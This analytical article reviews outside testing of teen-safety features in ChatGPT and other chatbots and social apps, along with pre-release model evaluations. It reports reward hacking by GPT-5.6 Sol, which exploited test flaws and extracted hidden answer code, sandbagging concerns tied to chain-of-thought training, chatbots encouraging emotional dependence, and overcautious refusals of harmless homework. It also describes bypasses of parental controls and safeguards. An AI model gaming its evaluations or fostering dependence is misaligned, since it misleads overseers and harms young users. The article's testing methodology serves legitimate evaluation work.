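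Tom Siegel, who directs the institute, answered in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had passed the activation period and still produced no alerts. The strength of this evidence depends on how many accounts he meant. If there were six, the absence of alerts is compatible with a true alert rate of up to 39%, and if there were only three, the limit is 63%. Timing also matters because half of the personas concerned eating disorders, for which alerts went live only on 10 September. One screenshot from a free, linked account is dated 17 September, so at least some testing on such accounts took place after those alerts went live, but the institute does not date each trial.

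The delay matters less to a parent than to someone studying the detector. A mother who links the accounts on the evening she becomes worried is in the same position as the testers. If OpenAI only held back alerts until the link became active, she would get one a few hours late, but the testers never received any. She cannot learn from the new sentence on the help page whether OpenAI ever acts on what her child wrote during the wait.

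Black-box testing cannot show which step failed when an alert didn't arrive. A parent receives an alert only if the link is active, software flags the message, a reviewer agrees, and OpenAI delivers the alert. The testers could see only whether it arrived. OpenAI's records would show which step failed for each conversation, and the institute could help by publishing the age of each link.

For comparison, the institute reports that a similar disclosure to AI mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. It concedes that some difference in how the systems work is reasonable because ChatGPT is a larger and more global product. The comparison still shows that a much faster response is possible on a small scale.

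### Answers to teenagers in crisis

The alert test was small, but the comparison of ChatGPT's answers used 201 marked prompts, which testers sent from 13-year-olds' accounts in both test periods.

| What the answer contained | Before | After | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −10 | −19 to −1 |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% | −10 | −19 to −1 |
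| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% | −3 | −11 to +5 |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 | +1 to +13 |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | −10 | −17 to −3 |

The percentages come from the institute. The intervals come from a standard calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent samples. On that basis, the fall in answers with a hotline is probably real but could be as small as one percentage point. The fall in answers with any resource could easily be chance, since it amounts to about six prompts.

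The "any resource" figure best matches what the psychiatrists decided in advance, because they marked prompts as needing a crisis resource, not specifically a hotline. The institute's headline that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals is also based on this figure. The miss rate was 23% before the launch and 26% after it, so most of the problem predates the teen version.

A paired analysis would be more informative. Because the testers used identical prompts, they could compare each answer with its earlier counterpart. Some prompts nearly always draw a hotline and others almost never do, and the unpaired calculation treats that variation as noise. The percentages imply that about 66 answers named a hotline before and 46 after. If 20 prompts lost the hotline and none gained it, the interval narrows to a fall of about 6 to 14 points. If all 66 lost it and 46 others gained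 it, the interval runs from roughly zero to 20. A reader needs only the number of prompts that changed in each direction to calculate the actual interval. Running every prompt several times in each window would also show how much the answers vary by chance.

The average combines much larger changes in opposite directions. On depression, the share of answers with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. If there were 30 such prompts, which would fit those percentages, the number of answers naming a hotline fell from 19 to one, a drop that chance would almost never produce. The share also fell from 44% to zero on mood and from 64% to 32% on psychosis, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share with any resource stayed at 88%. No answer about eating disorders named a hotline in either window.

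A chatbot could score perfectly on referrals by adding one to every answer, so the prompts that did not need a crisis resource are a useful check. ChatGPT did badly on these. The psychiatrists had marked none of the 30 ADHD prompts as needing a resource, but ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them. The institute worries that teenagers who see referrals too often will stop reading them.

The clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before. On a 13-year-old's account, ChatGPT refused to name a minimum number of calories or help hide a symptom from her mother, and it identified near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging as signs of physical danger. It generally did not facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in either test period.

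Answers also became about half as long, but they used more clinical vocabulary, and the average reading level on matched prompts rose from eighth grade to nearly tenth. Before the launch, virtually every answer to a marked prompt included a question, often one that checked whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% included one. ChatGPT now seldom asks the kind of question a human adult would want answered, such as whether a child who describes a deep cut is still bleeding.

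In response to the finding on referrals, OpenAI says its own larger-scale data show more hotlines displayed to under-18s during the period, Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids*. Both findings could be true. The number of hotlines displayed could rise because more teenagers used ChatGPT or wrote about suicide, even if a smaller share of distressed teenagers saw one. OpenAI's count could also include hotlines shown outside the text of an answer. Without the number of conversations that warranted a hotline, the increase does not refute the institute's result.

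### What changed between July and September

The institute writes that some protections "got worse with the new Teen mode". In its data, they got worse after the teen mode arrived, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the meantime, which the institute lists as a limitation. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, since in its system card for GPT-5.6, dated 6 August, in the middle of the first window, OpenAI reported that the new model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about self-harm. OpenAI was also experimenting on users during the second window, when ChatGPT interrupted one tester's conversation about psychosis to ask which of two answers from "a new version of ChatGPT" was better.

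The institute could have used adults' accounts as a control group by sending the same prompts from them before and after the launch. Any change on those accounts would have reflected a change in the model or other general updates, and only the additional change on teenagers' accounts would have pointed to the teen mode. The institute did use accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but only after the launch and for another purpose.

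The institute also did not measure how often two of its raters would give the same answer the same score. This hardly matters for hotlines, because an answer either names one or doesn't, but slightly stricter scoring in September could have produced the change of six answers out of 201.

None of these doubts affect the results from the second window taken alone. A parent who wants to know how ChatGPT answers a distressed 13-year-old doesn't need to know whether the model or the teen mode is responsible.

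### Friendliness and roleplay

The institute found hardly any change in tone. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. Testers sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects from the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most answers were functionally the same as in July, and some were nearly identical word for word. This is weak evidence that the model was not completely replaced between the testing periods.

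Some answers clearly broke OpenAI's rules on feelings and emotional dependence. ChatGPT told a tester that its favourite colour was probably deep blue. When another tester said friends thought she talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It usually referred teenagers to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but seldom when the concern was their attachment to ChatGPT.

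The institute's objections to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me" are more debatable, because a person trained to talk to suicidal teenagers might well use them. Removing them could make ChatGPT sound less like a friend, but it could also make a teenager less willing to keep reading. Since the institute gives no failure rate for this part, readers cannot tell how much its conclusion depends on such cases.

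ChatGPT refused every request for explicitly sexual or romantic roleplay, both before and after the launch. It was less reliable when the request was indirect. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the user's partner. It was also inconsistent about violence, although OpenAI's rules for under-18s ban even non-graphic violence in first-person roleplay. In one case it refused to act out a scene with a gun, then began narrating it in the next sentence.

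### Study Hours, Quiet Hours and breaks

The institute's clearest results concern parental controls, because a single successful bypass shows that a control isn't secure, without clinical judgement or a large sample. OpenAI describes Quiet Hours as blocking access to ChatGPT, but testers found that teenagers can get around them by changing the time zone on the device.

Study Hours are different because OpenAI never promised that they would lock teenagers into Study Mode. During the hours a parent chooses, ChatGPT puts "@study" in front of the teenager's messages, which turns on Study Mode. A teenager who deletes the prefix gets ordinary ChatGPT, which then completed every assignment in the tests. OpenAI confirmed to Fried that it deliberately lets teenagers leave Study Mode, because education experts and teenagers had advised it to make the feature flexible. The institute acknowledges that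 OpenAI's help page describes Study Hours accurately. Its remaining complaint is that parents would expect more from the name, which may be true, but the institute didn't test what parents believe.

Staying in Study Mode doesn't guarantee tutoring either. A pop-up with the option "Show me the answer" appeared in 43% of responses on the younger account, where Study Hours were on, and in 90% on the older one. Students who ignored the option usually got step-by-step help.

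With Study Mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of the institute's 80 trials, so ChatGPT usually detected the attempt to take a shortcut. It still completed the homework in every trial, compared with about 80% of trials before the launch. The trials used only a geometry problem set and a history writing task, and results might differ in other subjects.

The break reminders appeared less often than the press said they would at launch. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), a teenager would get one after 90 minutes of use within three hours. In nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw two reminders, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. ChatGPT seems to measure the length of one chat rather than the total time spent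 in the app, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each subject may never see a reminder.

### Teenagers on adult accounts

None of these protections help a teenager who registers as an adult unless OpenAI's age prediction detects that they are a minor. The institute registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and had testers behave like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about middle-school homework, puberty and needing their parents' permission. Some told ChatGPT that they were 13. It acknowledged this in its answers, once stating the age correctly, but OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teen version.

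OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that it deliberately relies on several signals. If it relied on one statement, it could misclassify an adult who wrote "I'm 13" in a joke or a story. However, the testers supplied many signals, including some that OpenAI says it uses. The test showed that someone who repeatedly says she is 13 can spend seven days outside the teen version, but it was too short to show whether OpenAI would eventually have moved the accounts there. A fair repeat would have to last longer than two weeks and include real adults who behave like adults, to measure false positives.

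OpenAI says users get some added content protections during the wait, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The institute saw no change. OpenAI's explanation also fits poorly with its January statement that it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age. It can remain unsure for up to two weeks, and during that time it gives the user a less safe experience than ChatGPT for Teens.

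### The rating and the tester's funders

To reach its "unacceptable risk" rating, the institute weighs how severe each harm would be against how likely it is, rather than averaging these results. It treats five severe harms as red lines. ChatGPT had to offer a resource for at least 95% of the marked prompts on each, and it fell short on suicide and self-harm, on psychosis and mania, and on disordered eating. Its overall referral rate was below the threshold before the launch as well, so the rating applies more to ChatGPT for teenagers in general than to the new features. The tests also don't show that barring teenagers would make them safer, because some would register as adults or use another chatbot, and the institute did not study either.

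The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that makers of some products the institute tests help fund its work. The institute lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders, along with several philanthropies and wealthy individuals. According to a CNN report carried by KRDO, it started with an annual budget of $20 million, and its funders have no say in its research.

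The institute's parent organisation, Common Sense Media, has ties to OpenAI beyond the funding. It earlier partnered with the company to produce AI guidelines and educational materials. According to Consumer Reports, it also helped advise OpenAI on the parental controls that the institute has now tested. In January 2026, the two merged their rival California ballot proposals into one measure that would require companies to check users' ages and give parents more control (Common Sense Media, 2026).

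These ties could bias the institute in either direction. A funder might hope for leniency, though OpenAI evidently didn't get it. But its competitor Anthropic is also a funder, and Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* notes that Common Sense Media rated Anthropic's chatbot Claude only a "moderate risk". Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter laws, and evidence that voluntary protections fail helps that campaign. However, Torney and Radesky wrote on launch day that separate, age-appropriate versions for minors were the right direction, so it was not hostile to the product in principle. The possible bias matters most where the institute had to use judgement, such as in deciding which phrases imply feelings or how much risk is unacceptable, and much less for Quiet Hours, which readers can test by changing the time zone on a phone.

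## Other tests with trial accounts

Outside groups had been registering accounts as invented teenagers for more than a year when ChatGPT for Teens launched. Most of their results no longer apply to current products, but they are still useful for judging the method because several groups tested similar claims in different ways.

### Early tests of ChatGPT's parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, and its announcement quoted Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who called them "a good starting point". Common Sense Media (2025) then tested the controls and reported on 23 October that alerts about suicide or self-harm frequently arrived more than 24 hours after the messages that triggered them. It rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers but credited OpenAI with "meaningful progress".

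Torney later told Engadget about a test in November 2025 in which alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive. Some never came, although the messages explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Either the group tested twice or Torney gave a slightly wrong month. Neither account gives the number of trials, so readers can't calculate how often the alerts failed. But even one two-day delay shows that a parent could learn of a crisis far too late.

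Torney also said that OpenAI might have made a lot of progress since then. The 2026 assessment found some evidence of progress on speed but none on reliability.

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit, ran its own test in November 2025. Zhu used a simulated teenager's account in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* and raised concerns about age checks, delayed enforcement, exposure to risky content and in-chat purchases. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) quotes FOSI's conclusion that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content".

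These three criticisms need different amounts of evidence. Anyone can confirm that the controls are optional, because a teenager has to agree to link accounts. One successful attempt shows that a bypass exists, and OpenAI had already conceded in its announcement that someone who tries can get past its guardrails. "Inconsistent" is a claim about frequency, so it needs a count of trials and failures, which FOSI's summary doesn't give. OpenAI has since added age prediction and the teen version, though the controls are still optional. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* points out that FOSI's test does not establish how the current product performs.

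A third group linked a child's account to a parent's inbox and tried seven kinds of risky conversation. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) report receiving some alerts about physical harm, pornography and health, but none about fraud, malware, hate speech or violations of privacy. They see this as a gap in the product, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI describes the alerts as covering "certain high-risk situations, such as indications of potential self-harm". A parent also might not want an email about every suspicious malware question.

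The same study also checked for false positives, which many persona tests leave out. ChatGPT often refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as anatomy homework, and parents weren't told about these refusals either. One weakness of the study is that an OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5, did most of the scoring. People reviewed every answer it marked as harmful but only 10% of those it passed. If ChatGPT 5 failed to recognize the same kinds of harm as the product being tested, reviewers would have missed most of the resulting errors.

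### The 53% figure

For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter regulation of online platforms, tested whether ChatGPT followed OpenAI's policy against enabling self-harm. Its researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds: a girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. They prepared 20 prompts for each. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, gave harmful responses to 45 of the 60 prompts.

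The researchers then sent each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers use a model directly. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. A response counted as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it included a warning. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

The 53% therefore applies to the API, which programmers use, and not to the teenagers' accounts. CCDH found that the API was safer than the app. Only 36 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful response through the API, even with 20 attempts at each. CCDH suggests that hidden instructions in the app may have made ChatGPT more compliant. Another possible reason is that testers in the app could keep trying after a refusal.

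The 1,200 responses also contain less information than their number suggests, because GPT-4o's behaviour depended mostly on the prompt and repeating a prompt added little. All 638 harmful responses came from 36 prompts, and about 89% of the 720 responses to those prompts were harmful. The other 24 prompts produced no harmful responses in 480 attempts. If all 1,200 responses were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, but with the 60 prompts as the sample, it is at least 11. CCDH wrote the prompts to probe for dangerous answers, so a different list could have produced a very different percentage. Even the larger margin doesn't account for this, because it assumes that CCDH drew the prompts at random from some larger set of questions.

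The Associated Press checked part of the evidence by reviewing more than three hours of the recorded conversations, as O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) describe in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. ChatGPT typically warned the supposed teenager and often gave a crisis hotline, but then supplied detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI did not address the findings directly, but said it was working on better ways to detect distress and respond to sensitive situations.

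CCDH later compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. Futurism reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers in 63 of 120 cases and GPT-4o in 52. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called the new model an "upgrade" that creates more potential harm. But a difference of 11 answers could easily be due to chance if the two sets were independent samples. GPT-4o's rate also differed between the two studies, at 53% in the first and 43% in the second, which is about as large as the difference between the models.

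OpenAI has changed both the model and the protections around it since these studies. In the 2026 assessment, which used different prompts, ChatGPT generally did not facilitate such harm. The 53% figure comes from one model in the summer of 2025, so it does not measure ChatGPT's current failure rate.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) also tested whether OpenAI answers complaints. European users can report harmful content through an online form. In September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old in Dublin used it to report 20 of GPT-5's answers. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they received one reply within two weeks, and it did not identify which report it answered. OpenAI may have acted on the other 19 reports without writing back, but the person who made them would have no way of knowing.

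### Whether chatbots turn away young children

ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all had policies against use by children under 13, although Google made an exception for parent-supervised accounts. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, checked whether the chatbots enforced these policies when a child revealed her age. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 automated chats, each in a new browser session without an account. In 720 of these, the user appeared to be 5, 7, 9 or 11 years old.

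When the user had directly disclosed an age, birthday or school grade and then asked the chatbot to guess how old she was, it placed her under 13 at least 93% of the time. No chatbot blocked her. The set-up implies 360 chats with such a disclosure, or 72 for each chatbot. With no blocks in 72 independent chats, a chatbot's true blocking rate could be at most about 4%.

Two researchers separately labelled a third of the data and agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This is partly because the main question, whether the chatbot kept answering, was simple. An AI model labelled the rest and matched the researchers' labels 94% of the time.

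The researchers suggest "willful ignorance", in which a company can recognise children but avoids admitting it. This explanation is less certain than the result. In one chat, ChatGPT calculated from a birth date that the user was 5, then insisted that the user was 16, which could equally be an ordinary mistake. The test also provides little evidence about OpenAI's age prediction, which relies partly on an account's history, because the testers had no accounts. Blocking a visitor who isn't logged in would achieve little if the child could open a new window.

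### Eighty-six features on social media

Social media companies have advertised child safety features for longer than AI companies have, and they offer more of them. The Cybersafety Research Center, run jointly by New York University and Northeastern University, tested 86 such features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The testing ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the non-profit Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. The team checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, according to its summary in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. The team calls this an audit, but it was a black-box test because it relied on what ordinary accounts could reveal.

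The researchers created accounts for children and for adults aged 25 or over. They tried each feature in ordinary use, then checked whether a teenager could get around it or an adult could get past the limits on contacting children. They did not test parental controls. Only 35 features passed both questions, and 51 failed. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives a breakdown that the headline number hides:

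| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Worked, and a child could realistically use it | 35 |
| Worked, but was hard to find or set up | 8 |
| Broken, but not hard to find | 22 |
| Broken and also hard to find | 12 |
| Missing, meaning that testers could not trigger it | 9 |

Broken features and hard-to-use features should be counted separately because they need different repairs. A company can fix a working feature that is buried in a menu by switching it on for everyone. If the four companies did that with every buried feature, only 8 more would pass, bringing the total to 43. If they repaired every broken feature without changing the menus, 22 more would pass, bringing the total to 57. A reader who knows only that 51 features "didn't work or were hard to use" can't tell that the main problem is features not working.

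A broken safety feature protects nobody and may lead parents to worry less than they should, while one buried in menus still protects the few families who find it. Testers can show that a feature is broken by recording what it does, but to show that it is too hard to find, they have to judge how many menus a 13-year-old would search through.

The researchers counted features as "broken" if they failed or if a child could trivially get around them, but could have reported the two groups separately. A break reminder that a teenager can dismiss may still persuade some teenagers to stop. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all let users postpone the reminder, and Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that Meta and YouTube consider this the intended design. Both companies add that teenagers cannot dismiss time limits set by parents, which the researchers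 did not test.

The failure rates were 73% on Snapchat, 66% on Instagram, 55% on YouTube and 50% on TikTok. Snapchat's rate is based on only 11 features, so two fewer failures would have brought it down to YouTube's level. The best results came from features that needed no action by the child. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private by default, and TikTok puts users under 13 in a version where they can watch videos but not search or send messages.

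The companies disputed much of this. TikTok said its internal review had found its features working as intended. Snapchat objected that many findings depended on deliberate attempts to get around protections. YouTube said 84% of parents who had used its supervision tools agreed that the tools gave them confidence. That figure reflects how parents feel, and the study did not cover supervision tools.

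Meta gave the most specific reply. It called the report "fundamentally flawed" and questioned some of the "missing" verdicts. Instagram is supposed to ask users to reconsider a hurtful comment, but no such prompt appeared when one test account bullied another. Meta said the prompt isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. It also said warnings about sensitive posts may not have appeared because the testers' feeds contained no sensitive posts. These objections are reasonable, since a feature that appears only under certain conditions can look missing to a tester who doesn't know them. OpenAI's objection about the three-hour wait was similar. But if a company doesn't publish the conditions, parents are misinformed too. Children can also be bullied by people they follow, so the condition on Instagram's prompt leaves some bullying uncovered.

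An earlier test of the same prompt also produced no warning when a tester posted an abusive comment that urged suicide. For that test, researchers tried 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers in September 2025. WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says* reports that about 64% were unavailable, ineffective or very easy to get around.

In another dispute, the two sides agree on what happened. Instagram stopped adults from starting conversations with teenagers who didn't follow them, but if the teenager wrote first, the adult could reply without restriction. The researchers considered the protection compromised, while Meta said that it worked as intended because the teenager had chosen to make contact. Meta had promised in 2021 to restrict adults from starting such conversations, and the feature does that. This doesn't establish whether it protects children from adults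 who persuade them to write first.

### Retesting an announced fix

Tests are especially useful just after a company says it has solved a problem. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused international outrage by producing sexualised images of real women and some children. On 14 January, Musk's social network X announced new limits intended to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

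According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine Reuters reporters tested the fix with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented to the changes. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable. When they tried again on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests.

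The first round began on the day of the announcement, when the changes might not have reached every user, but the chatbot still produced such images in the second round, about two weeks after the fix. Compliance fell from 82% to 67%, which does not show that xAI improved anything in between. The samples were so small that the true change could be anything from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3, and the fall may also reflect different requests.

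X's announcement was partly accurate. X had said that it would block these images in public posts on the platform and impose further limits where they are illegal. It had not promised to stop Grok from producing them everywhere. Reuters found that Grok's public account had stopped producing them in large numbers, but the separate chatbot had not. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" and did not address detailed questions.

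The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined every time. These refusals count against the possible defence that the requests were too unusual for any company to anticipate.

### What tests with chosen prompts can measure

CCDH and CNN made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how their testers posed as 13-year-old boys and discussed violent attacks with ten chatbots in 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. ASIS International reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Malwarebytes reports that ChatGPT helped in 61%.

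The testers chose the scenarios, and real conversations may look quite different, so the 61% figure does not measure the share of violent teenagers ChatGPT helps. The differences between products are more informative because the testers used the same scenarios for every company. These differences also show that a much lower rate was technically possible at the time.

Snapchat's complaint about untypical behaviour is a good objection when testers claim to measure how often something goes wrong, but a much weaker one when the protection is meant for untypical cases. An adult who wants to contact children will look for a way around the rules, so testers who never look for one would miss the main threat. Only the companies can say how often such cases occur among real users, because other people don't have the conversations.

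Ratings of harm are also uncertain, because two careful people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful when it includes dangerous details alongside a warning and a hotline. The UC Irvine researchers avoided most of this disagreement by checking whether a chatbot blocked the user. Where judgement is unavoidable, testers can publish how often their raters agreed and enough examples for readers to apply a stricter or looser standard.

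Outsiders can repeat these tests cheaply, and a company cannot choose the questions or delay the results. The tests need repeating because results go out of date quickly. For its European complaint, for example, CCDH tested GPT-5's answers on 16 September 2025, and OpenAI introduced the parental controls later that month. A useful report gives the date, the type of account and, where possible, the model.

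Publishing the prompts makes a test easier to repeat, but a company could then train its model to handle those exact prompts, and the model could do well on the next test without being safer in general. Ersoz and colleagues withheld theirs for another reason: some could help people defeat the protections. One solution is to publish some of the prompts and keep a similar set private for later tests.

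### Terms of use and legal protection

Many of these testers probably broke the companies' rules. Terms of use commonly require truthful registration details, restrict automated access and forbid attempts to get around safeguards. An adult who registers as a 13-year-old breaks the first rule, and a tester who uses software to run hundreds of chats may break the second. The company can close the accounts, which ends the test, or sue. X sued CCDH in 2023 over CCDH's methods of collecting data for research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. The risk of a lawsuit might deter a university researcher without a legal budget from starting such a study.

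As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for AI developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow reasonable rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for testing. The second promise matters because a company loses nothing by suspending an account, and the suspension can stop a study within minutes.

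Someone planning a crime could claim to be a researcher. Requiring testers to register with the company in advance would solve this, but it would also reveal which accounts to treat carefully, so the test would no longer show how the company treats ordinary customers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers instead. If such a body kept the list of accounts and disclosed an account only after the company suspended it, the company would not know about the test while it was running.

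A company's promise also cannot bind prosecutors. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. That policy covers the search for security flaws, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's dangerous advice or a missing parental alert would count as a security flaw.

Some tests could break the law or cause harm even if the company permits them. The Reuters reporters did not ask Grok for full nudity, which laws on abusive images may cover, and the researchers who tested Instagram in 2025 skipped two tools because checking them would have meant uploading harmful content. The most serious claims, those about sexual images of children, are the hardest to test because creating such images is illegal even for a test. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting AI developers and child protection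 organisations check whether models can produce these images, but only with its authorisation.

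## Outside testing of models before release

Some outside testers get a model before release, while its developer can still change it or hold it back. Testers with trial accounts have to wait until the product is on sale. The early testers often work with versions that are never released, and in return they accept the developer's terms on access, time and publication.

### From contract to system card

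A test usually begins with a non-disclosure agreement. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require testers to get the company's approval before publication and allow only non-commercial uses of the results. One excerpt waives the approval for results from any version that OpenAI has made generally available, so a tester under those terms could repeat its work after the release and publish the results without approval. OpenAI's veto therefore matters most for findings that nobody can reproduce with an ordinary account, such as those from a helpful-only version that will never go on sale. Another excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential too.

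The developer then decides what to give the testers. By default, OpenAI supplies the version it plans to release. For GPT-5, it gave versions with and without safeguards to the groups testing biology and cybersecurity. It let several other groups read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Where necessary, it agreed not to retain the testers' data.

Testing time is often short. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo could run the model at high volume with its reasoning visible on only two of those days.

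The tester also has to choose a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. OpenAI warns in its guidance on outside evaluations that a standard harness may suit comparisons between models but can make a model look less capable than it is if the harness lacks features the task requires. The developer usually knows best how to get good performance from its own model, so a tester who wants to show that a model cannot do something depends partly on the developer's advice.

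For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside biology specialists a helpful-only model and let them invent their own test scenarios. The specialists then scored how much the model would help someone with their expertise compared with a novice. This approach catches problems that a fixed list of questions would miss, but an expert may misjudge what a novice finds difficult.

The developer sees outside testers' findings before the public does, then summarizes them in the system card. Some testers also publish their own longer reports. METR, for example, gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, according to a comment by METR's Lucas Sato, and published its evaluation six days later.

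### The assurance checklist

The value of some test results depends on how the model was trained, which often only the developer knows. For example, a tester might read a model's chain of thought and find no sign that the model is underperforming on purpose. This is good evidence that it isn't, provided the developer did not reward or penalise the content of the reasoning during training. If the developer penalised reasoning that looked suspicious, the model may have learned to leave such reasoning out.

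In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI a list of questions, which it called an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it uncovered many cases of cheating.

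METR redacted some of the checklist's wording and details, so readers cannot judge it in full. It also removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato says none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

A developer's answers on a checklist are still its own claims, but they are more specific than a general assurance of careful testing. If a company states in writing that it never trained on the model's reasoning, an employee or an internal record could later show that the statement was false.

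Outsiders depend on such answers even more when they judge a model by comparing it with an earlier one. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because nothing critical had changed in its architecture or training incentives, which a tester cannot establish by running the model. Anthropic makes a similar comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, writing that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Any error in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to the assessment of Opus 5.

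### What METR could and couldn't confirm about GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model it had tested on the same harness. Sometimes it exploited flaws in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on what METR did with those attempts:

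| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting an attempt in which the model cheated as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

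METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own measurements.

METR's conclusion also supports a weaker claim than the one OpenAI made. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI writes that the model does not reach the "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is lower than Critical. A model could reach High without reaching Critical, so METR's conclusion could be right even if OpenAI's claim were wrong. A summary stating only that "METR agreed the model was below the danger threshold" would omit this difference.

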